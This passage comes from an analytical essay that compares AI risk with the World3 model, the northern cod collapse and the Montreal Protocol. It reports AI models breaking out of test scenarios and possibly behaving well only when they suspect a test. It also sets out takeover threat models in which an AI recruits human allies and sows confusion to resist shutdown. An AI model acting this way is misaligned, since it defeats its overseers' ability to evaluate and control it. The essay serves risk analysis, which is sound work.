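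This result is harder to interpret because the model may recognize when it is being tested. Suppose Mythos 5.2 behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test and otherwise broke out as often as Mythos 5. If it suspected a test in 96 percent of scenarios, it would break out in about 1.6 percent of them, which is 4 percent of Mythos 5's 39 percent rate. The 96 percent comes from a different test, but recognition alone could in principle produce a fall this large.

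There is some evidence against that explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 broke out in only 3.3 percent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. If Opus 5.5 achieved nearly the same result as Mythos 5.2 with less suspicion, better training probably accounts for much of the improvement. However, models may suspect a test without saying so, and Anthropic says that suspicion of being tested makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

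Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models, has given developers a new way to monitor them while some of the older ways are weakening. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text are now the basis of monitors the company uses in production. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. It has also shifted its focus from fully explaining how neural networks work, which has proved difficult, to safety work that could be useful within 18 months.

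### Erosion, lag and coincidence

Safety capacity can lag behind capability without shrinking, as with the outpaced safety practices that UK AISI pointed to in October. It can also shrink for reasons that have little to do with capability. The repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI, for example, followed an election that changed the government's priorities. A decline like this can do as much harm as erosion from overshoot, but it isn't part of a feedback loop, so there is no reason to expect further growth in capability to make it worse.

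One way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if capability stopped rising tomorrow. AI systems would probably stop getting better at recognizing tests, and researchers would have time to design better ones. Developers would face less competitive pressure to break their safety promises, because one that paused would no longer fall further behind. But people would still delegate work to the AI systems they already had, and their own skills could keep declining for years. This resembles the World3 scenario in which the soil deteriorates for 30 years after people stop trying to get richer.

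Skill loss is therefore the best candidate for erosion in the World3 sense, though AI use could cause it well before capability exceeds the ceiling. How much skill loss would lower safety capacity depends on what replaces the skill. A reviewer who can no longer find faults in code unaided may still catch more of them with an AI assistant than an expert once could alone. The danger is that the assistant might fail, or share the faults of the system it checks, when nobody is left who can notice. The existing data come from students, doctors, drivers and pilots, so it is unknown whether the people who oversee AI are losing skills they will need.

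## What would collapse, and whether it could recover

In World3, population and industry eventually decline because their own growth has used up the ore and soil they depend on. AI capability also grows, but it need not fall in a catastrophe. The chips, electricity and software behind it could all survive an event that ended human control. Capability might even grow faster afterwards, because nobody could slow it down.

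Anyone who predicts a collapse from AI has to say what would collapse. In one common argument, AI systems suddenly take control. In another, people gradually lose influence because institutions need them less. In a third, misuse or an accident causes a disaster, and only this one resembles the decline in World3.

### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes. In human extinction, no people remain. In irreversible civilisational collapse, people may survive, but they permanently lose the ability to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and even prosperous, but they have lost all meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic way of regaining it.

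These outcomes are all more extreme than the collapse in World3, where billions of people are still alive after the decline begins and nothing rules out a later recovery. Evidence that a disaster would be terrible also doesn't show that it would be permanent. A catastrophe that killed billions would fall short of extinction, and a society that hadn't recovered after a century might still recover later. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask for a separate explanation of why recovery would be impossible.

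### Sudden takeover

In November 2026 Paul Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto on the risk that AI systems will take over. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works to make advanced AI do what people intend, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano sees a high risk of a takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals would run the world as humans do now, and even the US president would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person would be to stop the US military.

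Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He also sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*, podcast interview notes). He considers a takeover less likely than the existence of AI capable of one, so he evidently thinks such a system might well exist for some time without taking over.

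The argument has roughly five steps:

1. AI speeds up AI research, and capability rises quickly.
2. Training gives a system goals its developers didn't intend, and their tests miss the problem.
3. The system becomes capable enough that an attempt to take control would probably succeed.
4. It makes the attempt, and people fail to stop it.
5. Human control ends, while AI capability continues to grow.

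Christiano's lectures help to explain the fourth step. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano expects such a system could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people. If a government tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether the problem was the AI, a company or the government itself.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, makes the best-known case that a takeover would be fatal. The book's online resources, quoted in *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divide AI development into "Before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and "After", when it could do so if it preferred. Developers have to align the AI, or give it the goals they intend, Before, and those goals have to hold up under the new conditions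 After. Yudkowsky had already written in *AGI Ruin* that failure on the first really dangerous try is fatal.

The argument therefore depends on there being no second attempt. Suppose each attempt at alignment has a 60 percent chance of success, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success is about 94 percent with three attempts, but only 60 percent with one. The argument doesn't require a long overshoot or erosion of the institutions responsible for safety, because the chance of success in this example is the same whether capability has been above the ceiling for a day or a decade, and even if those institutions are in perfect condition.

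Fast growth still matters, because it leaves less time to learn from weaker systems. Suppose developers can learn useful lessons only from systems with at least a quarter of the capability needed for a takeover. They have about seven months to learn them if capability doubles every 3.6 months, and two years if it doubles once a year.

Christiano himself raised perhaps the best objection to this argument in an earlier essay, quoted in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. He wrote that Yudkowsky often confuses the claim that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. The first claim could be true even if the second is false, in which case developers might reach the critical try well prepared. The break-ins of 2026, for example, were failures that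 people survived and could study.

Defenders of the book reply that those lessons come from systems that couldn't have won. The discussion in *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that an AI might attempt a takeover with only a 10 percent chance of success, because the AI expects more powerful ones to come later. A failed attempt would be a useful warning, but a system that is 95 percent sure of winning would still be in a situation that no earlier system had faced. Relying on such warnings would also be dangerous, because if seven independent attempts each had a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 52 percent.

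The reply shows that experiments can't prove a powerful AI safe, but researchers might still learn from them. How much of what they learn from weaker systems applies to stronger ones is an open empirical question. A Lawfare article on the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI. Christiano's current view is less hopeful than his objection might suggest. Patel reports that Christiano expects better training methods to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence.

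### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any attempt to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that even incremental AI development could erode human influence over the economy, the state and other systems until the loss amounts to an existential catastrophe. Existing trends and incentives might be enough to cause this.

A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a practical reason to keep workers healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI systems take over most of the work, the government can collect its revenue from the companies that own those systems, and this reason weakens. Officials would also hand over more decisions to AI because it would decide faster and better. People may still vote, but voting may change little if their government no longer needs their work or fully understands its own decisions.

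Sienicki and Sienicki point out that each act of delegation to AI can be reasonable even though together these acts weaken the institutions through which people could object or change course. The argument depends on a broader kind of erosion than the one in World3, since growing AI use lowers human influence even before capability exceeds any particular ceiling. There may be no obvious moment to raise the alarm.

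*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version with a more abrupt ending, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. In its example, AI spreads widely and displaces people from paid work until they can't afford basic necessities.

That example also shows a weakness in the argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. But people without incomes would stop being customers, which would reduce the money available for AI development, and those who still had political power would probably resist. Either could slow AI down before the loss of influence became permanent.

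Kulveit and colleagues offer a partial answer, arguing that people could lose influence without any single transformative advance. Businesses and governments could keep adopting existing AI systems through a slowdown in research, and each would still have a reason to replace workers if its competitors did. Lost customers would also matter less if AI-run companies sold mostly to each other, to governments and to a few wealthy owners. A crux is therefore whether such an economy could last. Gradual disempowerment would slow itself if AI developers continue to depend on mass prosperity, but otherwise human influence can decline while AI continues to grow.

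### Misuse and accidents

A disaster would probably damage AI development along with everything else. Suppose someone uses AI to design a pathogen that spreads faster than doctors can respond. Workers fall ill or stay at home, so power stations and chip factories run short of staff and supplies. Data centres then lack electricity and replacement parts, and investors have more urgent uses for their money. An accident in an AI-run power grid could have similar effects.

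The AI case resembles World3 because AI growth damages the society that supplies its chips, power and customers. The collapse could be faster, since a pandemic could do in months the damage that depleted mines and worn-out soil do over decades. AI capability may also fall less than the economy, because a trained model is a file and copies can survive when data centres close. Once society rebuilt enough hardware to run the model, the danger could return before anyone had a defence.

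This argument depends on the lag between capability and defence, and unlike in a takeover, the length of the lag matters. If each year with a dangerous tool and no adequate defence carries a 2 percent risk of disaster, the total risk is 2 percent after one year but about 18 percent after ten. A faster response therefore reduces the risk, even if it comes after capability has passed the ceiling.

However, a disaster is far from a permanent end state. Sienicki and Sienicki note that human populations are widely dispersed and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees. An argument that humanity would go extinct therefore has to include how the last survivors would die, and an argument that collapse would be irreversible has to include why survivors could never rebuild. A fall in AI development would also remove part of the original cause, at least for a while.

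Those who fear a permanent collapse can reply that recovery depends on what survives. Two disasters with the same death toll could lead to very different futures if only one of them left libraries, skilled workers and functioning governments. People might also make the damage worse by fighting over what remained. World3 leaves out war, which is partly why Meadows and colleagues consider the model highly optimistic. But the possibility of a worse disaster doesn't show that AI is likely to cause a permanent collapse, and the case for that is much weaker than the case for severe damage.

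### What recovery would require

Recovery means something different in each case, and the term doesn't apply to extinction. The table lists the outcome each argument most directly supports, but a takeover or a large enough disaster could also kill everyone.

| Argument | What falls | AI capability afterwards | Outcome | What recovery would require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | Human control, perhaps population | Keeps growing | Permanent disempowerment or extinction | Regaining control from a more capable opponent |
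| Gradual disempowerment | Human influence | Probably keeps growing | Permanent disempowerment | Institutions through which people can still take decisions back |
| Misuse or accident | Population and industry | Falls, though models may survive | Severe damage, perhaps irreversible collapse | Enough people, knowledge and cooperation to rebuild |

For recovery after a disaster, Sienicki and Sienicki require only enough capacity for a viable civilisation, which might have different institutions and technologies from the earlier one. Recovery from disempowerment is more demanding in one respect, since even a prosperous society would not count as recovered unless people had the practical ability to challenge AI decisions and change the systems' objectives.

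People who have little influence at a given moment haven't necessarily lost it for good. Many colonised peoples had little say in their own government for generations and later won independence. But their rulers usually depended on local labour and officials, which gave the colonised leverage that people might lose if AI could do all the work. The takeover argument's claim of permanence is plausible because it involves an opponent that is more capable than people and doesn't need them.

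Sienicki and Sienicki also show why better preparation for disasters can't cover every case. They divide the chance of a permanent outcome into two parts:

P(permanent outcome) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent outcome without C)

C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused through AI, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes if it happens. If, for illustration, C has a probability of 10 percent, Q is 95 percent, and gradual disempowerment without such a catastrophe has a probability of 2 percent, the total chance of a permanent outcome is 0.5 plus 2, or 2.5 percent. Food stores, backup power and other preparations might raise Q to 99 percent, but the total would still be 2.1 percent, because they do nothing about a loss of influence that happens without a disaster.

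### The collapse of the northern cod

The northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, is a real case in which growth, bad information and a late response led to collapse. The fishery yielded about 250,000 tonnes a year in the century before 1950, according to *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992). Larger ships then arrived with trawls that could reach the deep waters where cod gathered to spawn. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968. The stock of fish aged three and over fell from about 3 million tonnes in the early 1960s to about 0.5 million by the late 1970s, according to *Stock Assessment of Northern (2J3KL) Cod in 2006* (2006).

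Canada extended its fishing zone to 200 nautical miles in 1977 and cut foreign quotas. The stock partly recovered, to just over 1 million tonnes in the mid-1980s. Investors and fishers became confident again. Emery reports that a government task force in 1982 expected Canada's quota to reach 400,000 tonnes by 1987, but the quota never went above 266,000.

Even that was too high, because scientists had overestimated the stock. Baird, Bishop and Murphy explain why in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*. The commercial catch rate more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, which looked like evidence of more fish, but part of the increase came from fleets getting better at finding and catching them. Research surveys consistently gave lower estimates. The scientists had no grounds for giving either source more weight, so they usually chose a figure midway between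 the two. An unusually high survey result in 1986 then seemed to confirm the higher estimates. Later analysis put the 1986 stock at only about 60 percent of the 1987 estimate.

By early 1989 the scientists had recognised the error, and their revised estimate implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes. But the fisheries minister set the quota at 235,000 tonnes to "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size", as Emery records. The fishery supported about 31,000 jobs, directly and indirectly. The table shows how slowly the response took effect.

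| Year | Quota (tonnes) | Reported catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | None | 810,000 |
| 1974 | 657,000 | 372,000 |
| 1978 | 135,000 | 138,000 |
| 1988 | 266,000 | 269,000 |
| 1989 | 235,000 | 253,000 |
| 1990 | 199,000 | 219,000 |
| 1991 | 190,000 | 150,000 |

The 1974 quota didn't limit fishing, because it was far above what the fleets could catch. By 1991 the fleets were again failing to reach the quota, this time after nearly three years of cuts that were too small. The government announced a moratorium in 1992, more than three years after the revised estimate. By then the spawning stock had fallen to between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes, from about 400,000 four years earlier and 1.6 million thirty years earlier.

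Fishing was not the only cause. The sea was exceptionally cold, and the stock of capelin, a small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that the natural mortality rate among cod aged five and over peaked at 2.5 around 1992 to 1994. At that rate, about 92 percent would die within a year even without fishing. The rate had previously been below 0.4, at which no more than a third would die.

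### A slow and incomplete return

The stock remained very low through the 1990s even though fishing had dropped sharply. *Increased natural mortality at low abundance can generate an Allee effect* suggests that one reason may be an Allee effect, a fall in a population's growth rate when its numbers get very low. If each fish is more likely to die when there are few others, a depleted stock recovers slowly even without fishing. But in the simpler logistic model, growth per animal is fastest when numbers are lowest.

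In their 30-year update, Meadows and colleagues wrote that the collapse of northern cod may have pushed the species to "biological extinction", but it survived. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that the spawning stock reached 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026, with a 95 percent interval from 423,000 to 696,000. It gives a 70 percent probability that the stock is in the "Healthy Zone", the best of its three categories. The moratorium ended in 2024 after 32 years, during most of which Canada still allowed limited fishing near the coast. The quota rose from 18,000 tonnes in 2024 to 38,000 in 2025, according to SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*. VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in 'Healthy Zone,' Quotas Increased* (2026) reports a 2026 quota of just under 60,000 tonnes, which is about 7 percent of the 1968 catch.

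Critics dispute the word "healthy". In *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026), Oceana Canada attributes the new status mostly to changed benchmarks and warns against raising quotas too fast. The limit below which the government considers the stock critical is now about 240,000 tonnes. It used to be about 830,000, judging by *Current freezing and thawing scenarios employed by North Atlantic fisheries*, which reports that the 2019 spawning stock of 398,000 tonnes was 48 percent of the limit. Under the old limit, the 2026 stock would still be critical, at about 65 percent of it, although the comparison is rough because the scientists have also changed their model.

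Fisheries and Oceans Canada accepts that the official status of the cod stock has improved more than the increase in fish justifies. But it also estimates that the spawning stock has nearly doubled from 284,000 tonnes in 2022. Oceana Canada is therefore right that the status overstates the recovery, but probably wrong that there has been no meaningful increase in cod.

Two neighbouring stocks have done much worse. Cod off Newfoundland's south coast have been in the critical zone since 2000, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada. Cod in the northern Gulf of St Lawrence have been there since 1990, and their spawning stock was at 30 percent of its limit in 2025 (Fisheries and Oceans Canada, 2026). Survivors make recovery from a collapse possible but don't guarantee it.

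The Canadian government survived the collapse of the northern cod fishery and could restrict fishing for three decades while the stock slowly grew back. Surviving governments might be able to restrict AI in the same way after a disaster caused by misuse. Yudkowsky, Soares and Christiano fear an AI takeover that would remove the power to impose such restrictions, so that people could not recover even after a long wait.

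## Slowing growth, raising the limit and shortening the delay

A society can try to prevent overshoot by slowing growth, raising the limit or responding sooner. The formula peak/limit = 2^(D/d), where D is the response delay and d is the doubling time, makes them easy to compare. Suppose capability starts at a quarter of the limit and doubles every 3.6 months, nothing slows it before it reaches the limit, and the response takes effect 12 months after it crosses the limit.

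| Change | Time until capability reaches the ceiling | Peak, relative to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 months | 10 times |
| Ceiling raised fourfold, once | 14.4 months | 10 times |
| Delay halved | 7.2 months | 3.2 times |
| Growth rate halved | 14.4 months | 3.2 times |
| Delay and growth rate both halved | 14.4 months | 1.8 times |

Raising the limit once only postpones the overshoot, whereas halving the growth rate also reduces its size by about two-thirds. The formula has only one limit, but World3 has several, and when one is raised, growth often reaches another.

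### Adding technology to World3

Meadows and colleagues tested technological solutions by changing the model's assumptions step by step, with most changes starting in 1975. In the table, the first four runs build on each other. The last two also keep the extra resources, recycling and pollution control.

| Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Also recycling, so that industry needs a quarter as much new material per unit of output | Pollution |
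| Also a quarter as much pollution per unit of output | Food shortage, once farmland runs out |
| Also twice the yield per hectare | Pollution |
| Perfect birth control instead of higher yields | Food shortage, about 20 years later than without it |
| Perfect birth control and higher yields | Eroded land, scarce resources and pollution, all before 2100 |

The fourth run shows why the improvements don't last. Pollution per unit of output falls to a quarter of its earlier level, but industrial output soon doubles twice, which brings total pollution back to where it started.

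Meadows and colleagues thought these assumptions were unrealistically optimistic, partly because the last units of pollution are so expensive to remove. At one sugar plant, keeping all organic waste out of the water would have cost 100 times as much as removing 30 percent of it. In a scenario from their 2004 update, they combined pollution control, higher yields and protection against erosion. After 2070, these technologies and the rising cost of mining together needed more capital than the economy could supply, and the economy declined abruptly.

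The 1972 results depend on the assumptions that population and capital keep growing until something stops them and that each improvement happens only once. If pollution per unit of output instead halved every time output doubled, total pollution would never rise.

### Limiting both growth loops

Meadows and colleagues then tried restricting growth itself. In one run, births equal deaths from 1975 and nothing else differs from the standard run. Industrial capital then grows even faster, uses up the resources and collapses. Holding capital constant while population grows doesn't prevent collapse either.

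Stopping the growth of both population, in 1975, and capital, in 1985, prevents collapse in the model. But even an economy of constant size uses up ore, so industrial output eventually falls. To make the stability last, Meadows and colleagues had to add several other changes. Industry uses a quarter as much material and emits a quarter as much pollution per unit of output. People buy more services and fewer goods, farmers protect the soil, and machines last longer. The world then has slightly more people than in the early 1970s, with more than twice as much food each and an average lifetime of nearly 70 years.

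No government could halt population growth overnight, so a further run replaces that rule with perfect birth control and an average desired family of two children. The population settles at a higher level and people have fewer goods, but the system is still stable. If the same policies start in 2000 instead of 1975, the system is no longer stable, and shortages of food and resources appear before 2100. During the 25-year delay, the world uses about as many resources as it would have used in 125 years under the earlier start.

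In the 2004 update, Meadows and colleagues report that a similar package introduced in 2002 leads to a sustainable world of nearly eight billion people, and that starting in 1982 would have led to just over six billion with higher living standards. A start in 2000 had failed in the 1972 run, but that run made fixed improvements, whereas in the newer scenario people keep developing the technologies until there is enough food per person. Waiting leaves worse options in both versions of the model, but the date at which it becomes too late depends heavily on the assumptions.

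### Which of these results apply to AI

The failure of one-sided limits carries over fairly well to AI development, which grows through both hardware and software. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms alone triple effective computing power every year, so if governments froze the supply of chips, effective computing power would double about every 7.6 months instead of every 3.6. Growth would be much slower, and the true effect might be larger because researchers need chips for their experiments, but growth would not stop.

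A pause in AI would be more stable than World3's constant economy in one respect, because an unchanged AI system doesn't use up safety capacity the way a factory uses up ore. People might still lose skills by relying on it, though. The difficulty is more likely to be political. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, the jump a developer could make by breaking the agreement would grow each month, and so would the temptation to break it.

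World3's lesson about waiting applies less well to AI. Late policies fail in World3 because the resources are gone, and AI has no comparable stock. A pause could therefore work as well in two years as today, if nothing irreversible happened first and safety capacity hadn't eroded. It might work better, since more capable AI could do more safety research during the pause. The argument against waiting is that nobody knows where the limit is. At the present pace, waiting six months for AI that is better at safety research means accepting more than three times the capability.

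Meadows and colleagues wanted society to ask, for every successful technology, which limit growth would meet next. The same question applies to AI. If researchers solved alignment, developers could safely build much more capable systems, and the next danger might be the people who control them.

### Problems that can wait for better AI

Some people hope that AI will raise the limit. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider the argument that only alignment needs attention now. According to this argument, a misaligned superintelligence will take over and make other preparations irrelevant, while an aligned one can solve the remaining problems better than people can.

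They accept this argument for some problems. If AI will soon discover drugs far faster than people do, extra human research today helps patients only until then. Nanotechnology will probably arrive late enough that most preparation for it can also wait.

But other problems come too early for superintelligence to help solve them. A small group might use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country, and would then also control any later superintelligence that could have reversed the coup. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before the danger of an AI takeover, because AI can take power more easily with help from people who already have some.

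Other solutions take time no matter how intelligent the adviser is. Governments can need years to negotiate a treaty or build an institution, and officials usually serve fixed terms. Some agreements are also possible only while the outcome is uncertain. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future resources to a 20 percent chance of having everything, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to share.

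AI's contribution to safety capacity depends on whether it can help before a problem arrives, and how long before. Suppose AI becomes able to solve a problem at half the capability at which the problem becomes dangerous. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, people have 3.6 months to get the answer and act on it. That may be enough time to fix a software flaw, but it isn't enough to set up a new international agency. Early work can give people more time. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting useful data in advance and making sure that officials can use the best AI systems, since even a few months could matter.

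Alignment research is harder to hand over to AI, because people would have to trust the system doing the research before they knew how to make it trustworthy. They could still give it work they can check, such as looking for flaws in training environments. Even with AI doing the research, oversight may fall behind if it is a harder field than capability research.

### Testing, reporting and deciding in advance

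In their 2004 guidelines, Meadows and colleagues recommend looking actively for signs of stress and deciding in advance what to do about them. In AI, developers or governments can make an "if-then" commitment, which sets out the safeguards they will apply if tests find a particular dangerous capability. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that such a commitment places little burden on whoever makes it while its condition isn't met. They also propose agreeing on a trigger for wider action, such as the point when AI has automated half of machine-learning researchers' work. Without one, a series of modest advances might never seem alarming enough to act on.

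Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a related proposal in June 2026. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* that needs a whole day to say hello. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wants mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and that he wants the government to have legal power to block dangerous deployments.

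Tests before release can reveal a danger while the developer still has the only copy of a model. But the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing, so some checks would have to start earlier, before a developer gave a model internet access or used it in research. Requiring checks before research use would also slow growth, because developers would have to wait before using each new model to help build the next.

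Faster incident reporting would have a smaller effect. If OpenAI had warned other developers three weeks earlier, they would have gained about a fifth of a doubling time in which to respond. That would help them close a particular security hole, but it wouldn't make up for a government that needs a year to respond.

### Why slowing alone is difficult

World3 has no rival countries, so nobody takes advantage when its people decide to stop growing. In Butterick's account, Joseph Tainter agreed with *The Limits to Growth* that research can't keep growth going forever, but rejected deliberate economic slowdown because real states have rivals. He argued that complex societies now cover the planet and compete with each other, so one that slowed to avoid a future collapse would risk being dominated by the others now. He expected any future collapse to be global, because competitors would keep pace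 with each other until they all failed.

AI developers and the countries that host them have a version of this problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse think strict testing rules would probably need international agreement, since rules adopted by only some countries could just favour the others. Alternatively, the leading country could build a large enough lead to slow down during the most dangerous period. It could offer its rivals a share of the benefits in return for accepting that lead, though they would need a reason to believe the promise.

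Their third suggestion is to speed AI up now. If researchers made the easier software improvements early, fewer would be left for a later explosion, so that explosion would be slower and easier to manage. This might reduce the overshoot, but capability would reach the ceiling sooner, which is a bad trade if the ceiling is lower than expected.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) use game theory to work out how much safety competing teams would give up. Their model has n teams, each with a capability c drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

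A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, so every team chooses the same s. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than letting a rival win. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its project is now riskier, which costs ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

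s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. Safety therefore falls as teams or enmity increase, and rises when skill matters more than cutting corners.

The results below follow from the paper's formulas with μ = 1, which means that a team gains as much by dropping all precautions as by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
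|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model, more information about capability makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak, or knows a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. This result applies only to openness about capability, since the model assumes that every team already understands the danger perfectly. Reports of accidents could still help real developers who underestimate it.

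The same model can test Tainter's argument. Two teams with e = 1 and no information about capability normally both choose s = 0.5. If one publicly and irrevocably commits to full safety, the other faces less pressure, and its best choice is to raise its own safety to about 0.82. The risk of disaster falls from 50 to 12 percent. The careful team wins only a third of the time, but its project always succeeds when it wins, so it is better off. If one of five teams makes the same commitment, the other four still race each other at a safety level of about 0.25. The risk falls only from 80 to 75 percent, and the careful team almost never wins.

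So one team slowing down by itself can sometimes help, but this works best with few competitors and a binding promise. Even with two teams, the careful one could gain by secretly cutting corners once its rival relaxed. The result also assumes that the rival fears a disaster as much as the careful team does. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging teams and making agreements that let everyone take more precautions than they would alone.

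### Agreements among competitors

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports that on 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Within nine hours that day, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

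Six days later, four people who pay for chatbot subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They object to rivals replacing competition with a private agreement, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

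Amodei had anticipated the legal problem, writing that the government didn't need to join the companies' talks but should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed federal safety requirements but said the work didn't need to wait for an exemption. But President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would support an exemption, because the companies could use it to stifle competition.

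The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that a competitive market encourages responsibility, but in the race model, competition leads every team to take more risk than any of them would like. The lawyers' argument is more convincing for failures that customers notice, but the race model is a better guide to disasters that fall on everyone. Hawley's worry is also reasonable, since a pact to slow dangerous research could easily become a pact to keep prices high.

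Legal uncertainty can delay a response. According to a Lawfare article on coordinated pauses, one leading developer has written that it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. The article argues that fear of antitrust law discourages such cooperation. Government limits would avoid this problem, but none of the first deadlines under the White House accord concerns the pace of development.

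### How the world corrected the damage to the ozone layer

Rivals have agreed to limit a dangerous technology before. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that don't catch fire or poison people, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Production of the two main types grew by more than 10 percent a year from 1950 to 1974, fast enough to double in less than seven years.

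In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields life from most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and a few other countries took similar steps. World production of CFCs fell for several years, then rose again as other uses grew.

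The damage was worse than scientists had expected. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone layer above their station had lost about a third of its springtime thickness. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values too, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As the evidence improved, governments agreed in 1990 to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 and received money to help them switch.

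This was still overshoot. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for 50 to 100 years, and ozone-destroying chlorine over Antarctica kept rising until about 2000, when it was roughly twice its 1980 level. According to a 2022 assessment for the United Nations, ozone should return to 1980 levels around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, 92 years after the first warning.

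The ozone layer can recover after such a slow response because sunlight constantly makes new ozone. Chlorine destroys ozone without destroying the process that replaces it, so the limit doesn't erode. The response also came before the damage was overwhelming. In a later NASA simulation with no treaty and 3 percent yearly growth in ozone-destroying chemicals, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065.

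### What AI shares with the ozone case

The most important similarity is the small number of producers. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a few companies now develop the most capable AI. In 1986 DuPont began supporting international limits, which would also bind its competitors. An AI developer that offers to pause if others do has a similar interest. But finished AI models are easy to copy, and developers of open-weight models are only months behind the leaders. Factories and chips are easier to control than copies of a model, so governments would probably have more success limiting the training of new models than recalling old ones.

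The Montreal Protocol also dealt with Tainter's problem by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so refusing to join meant losing customers and suppliers. Governments could similarly restrict trade in advanced AI chips, though a country with its own chip industry would lose less by staying out.

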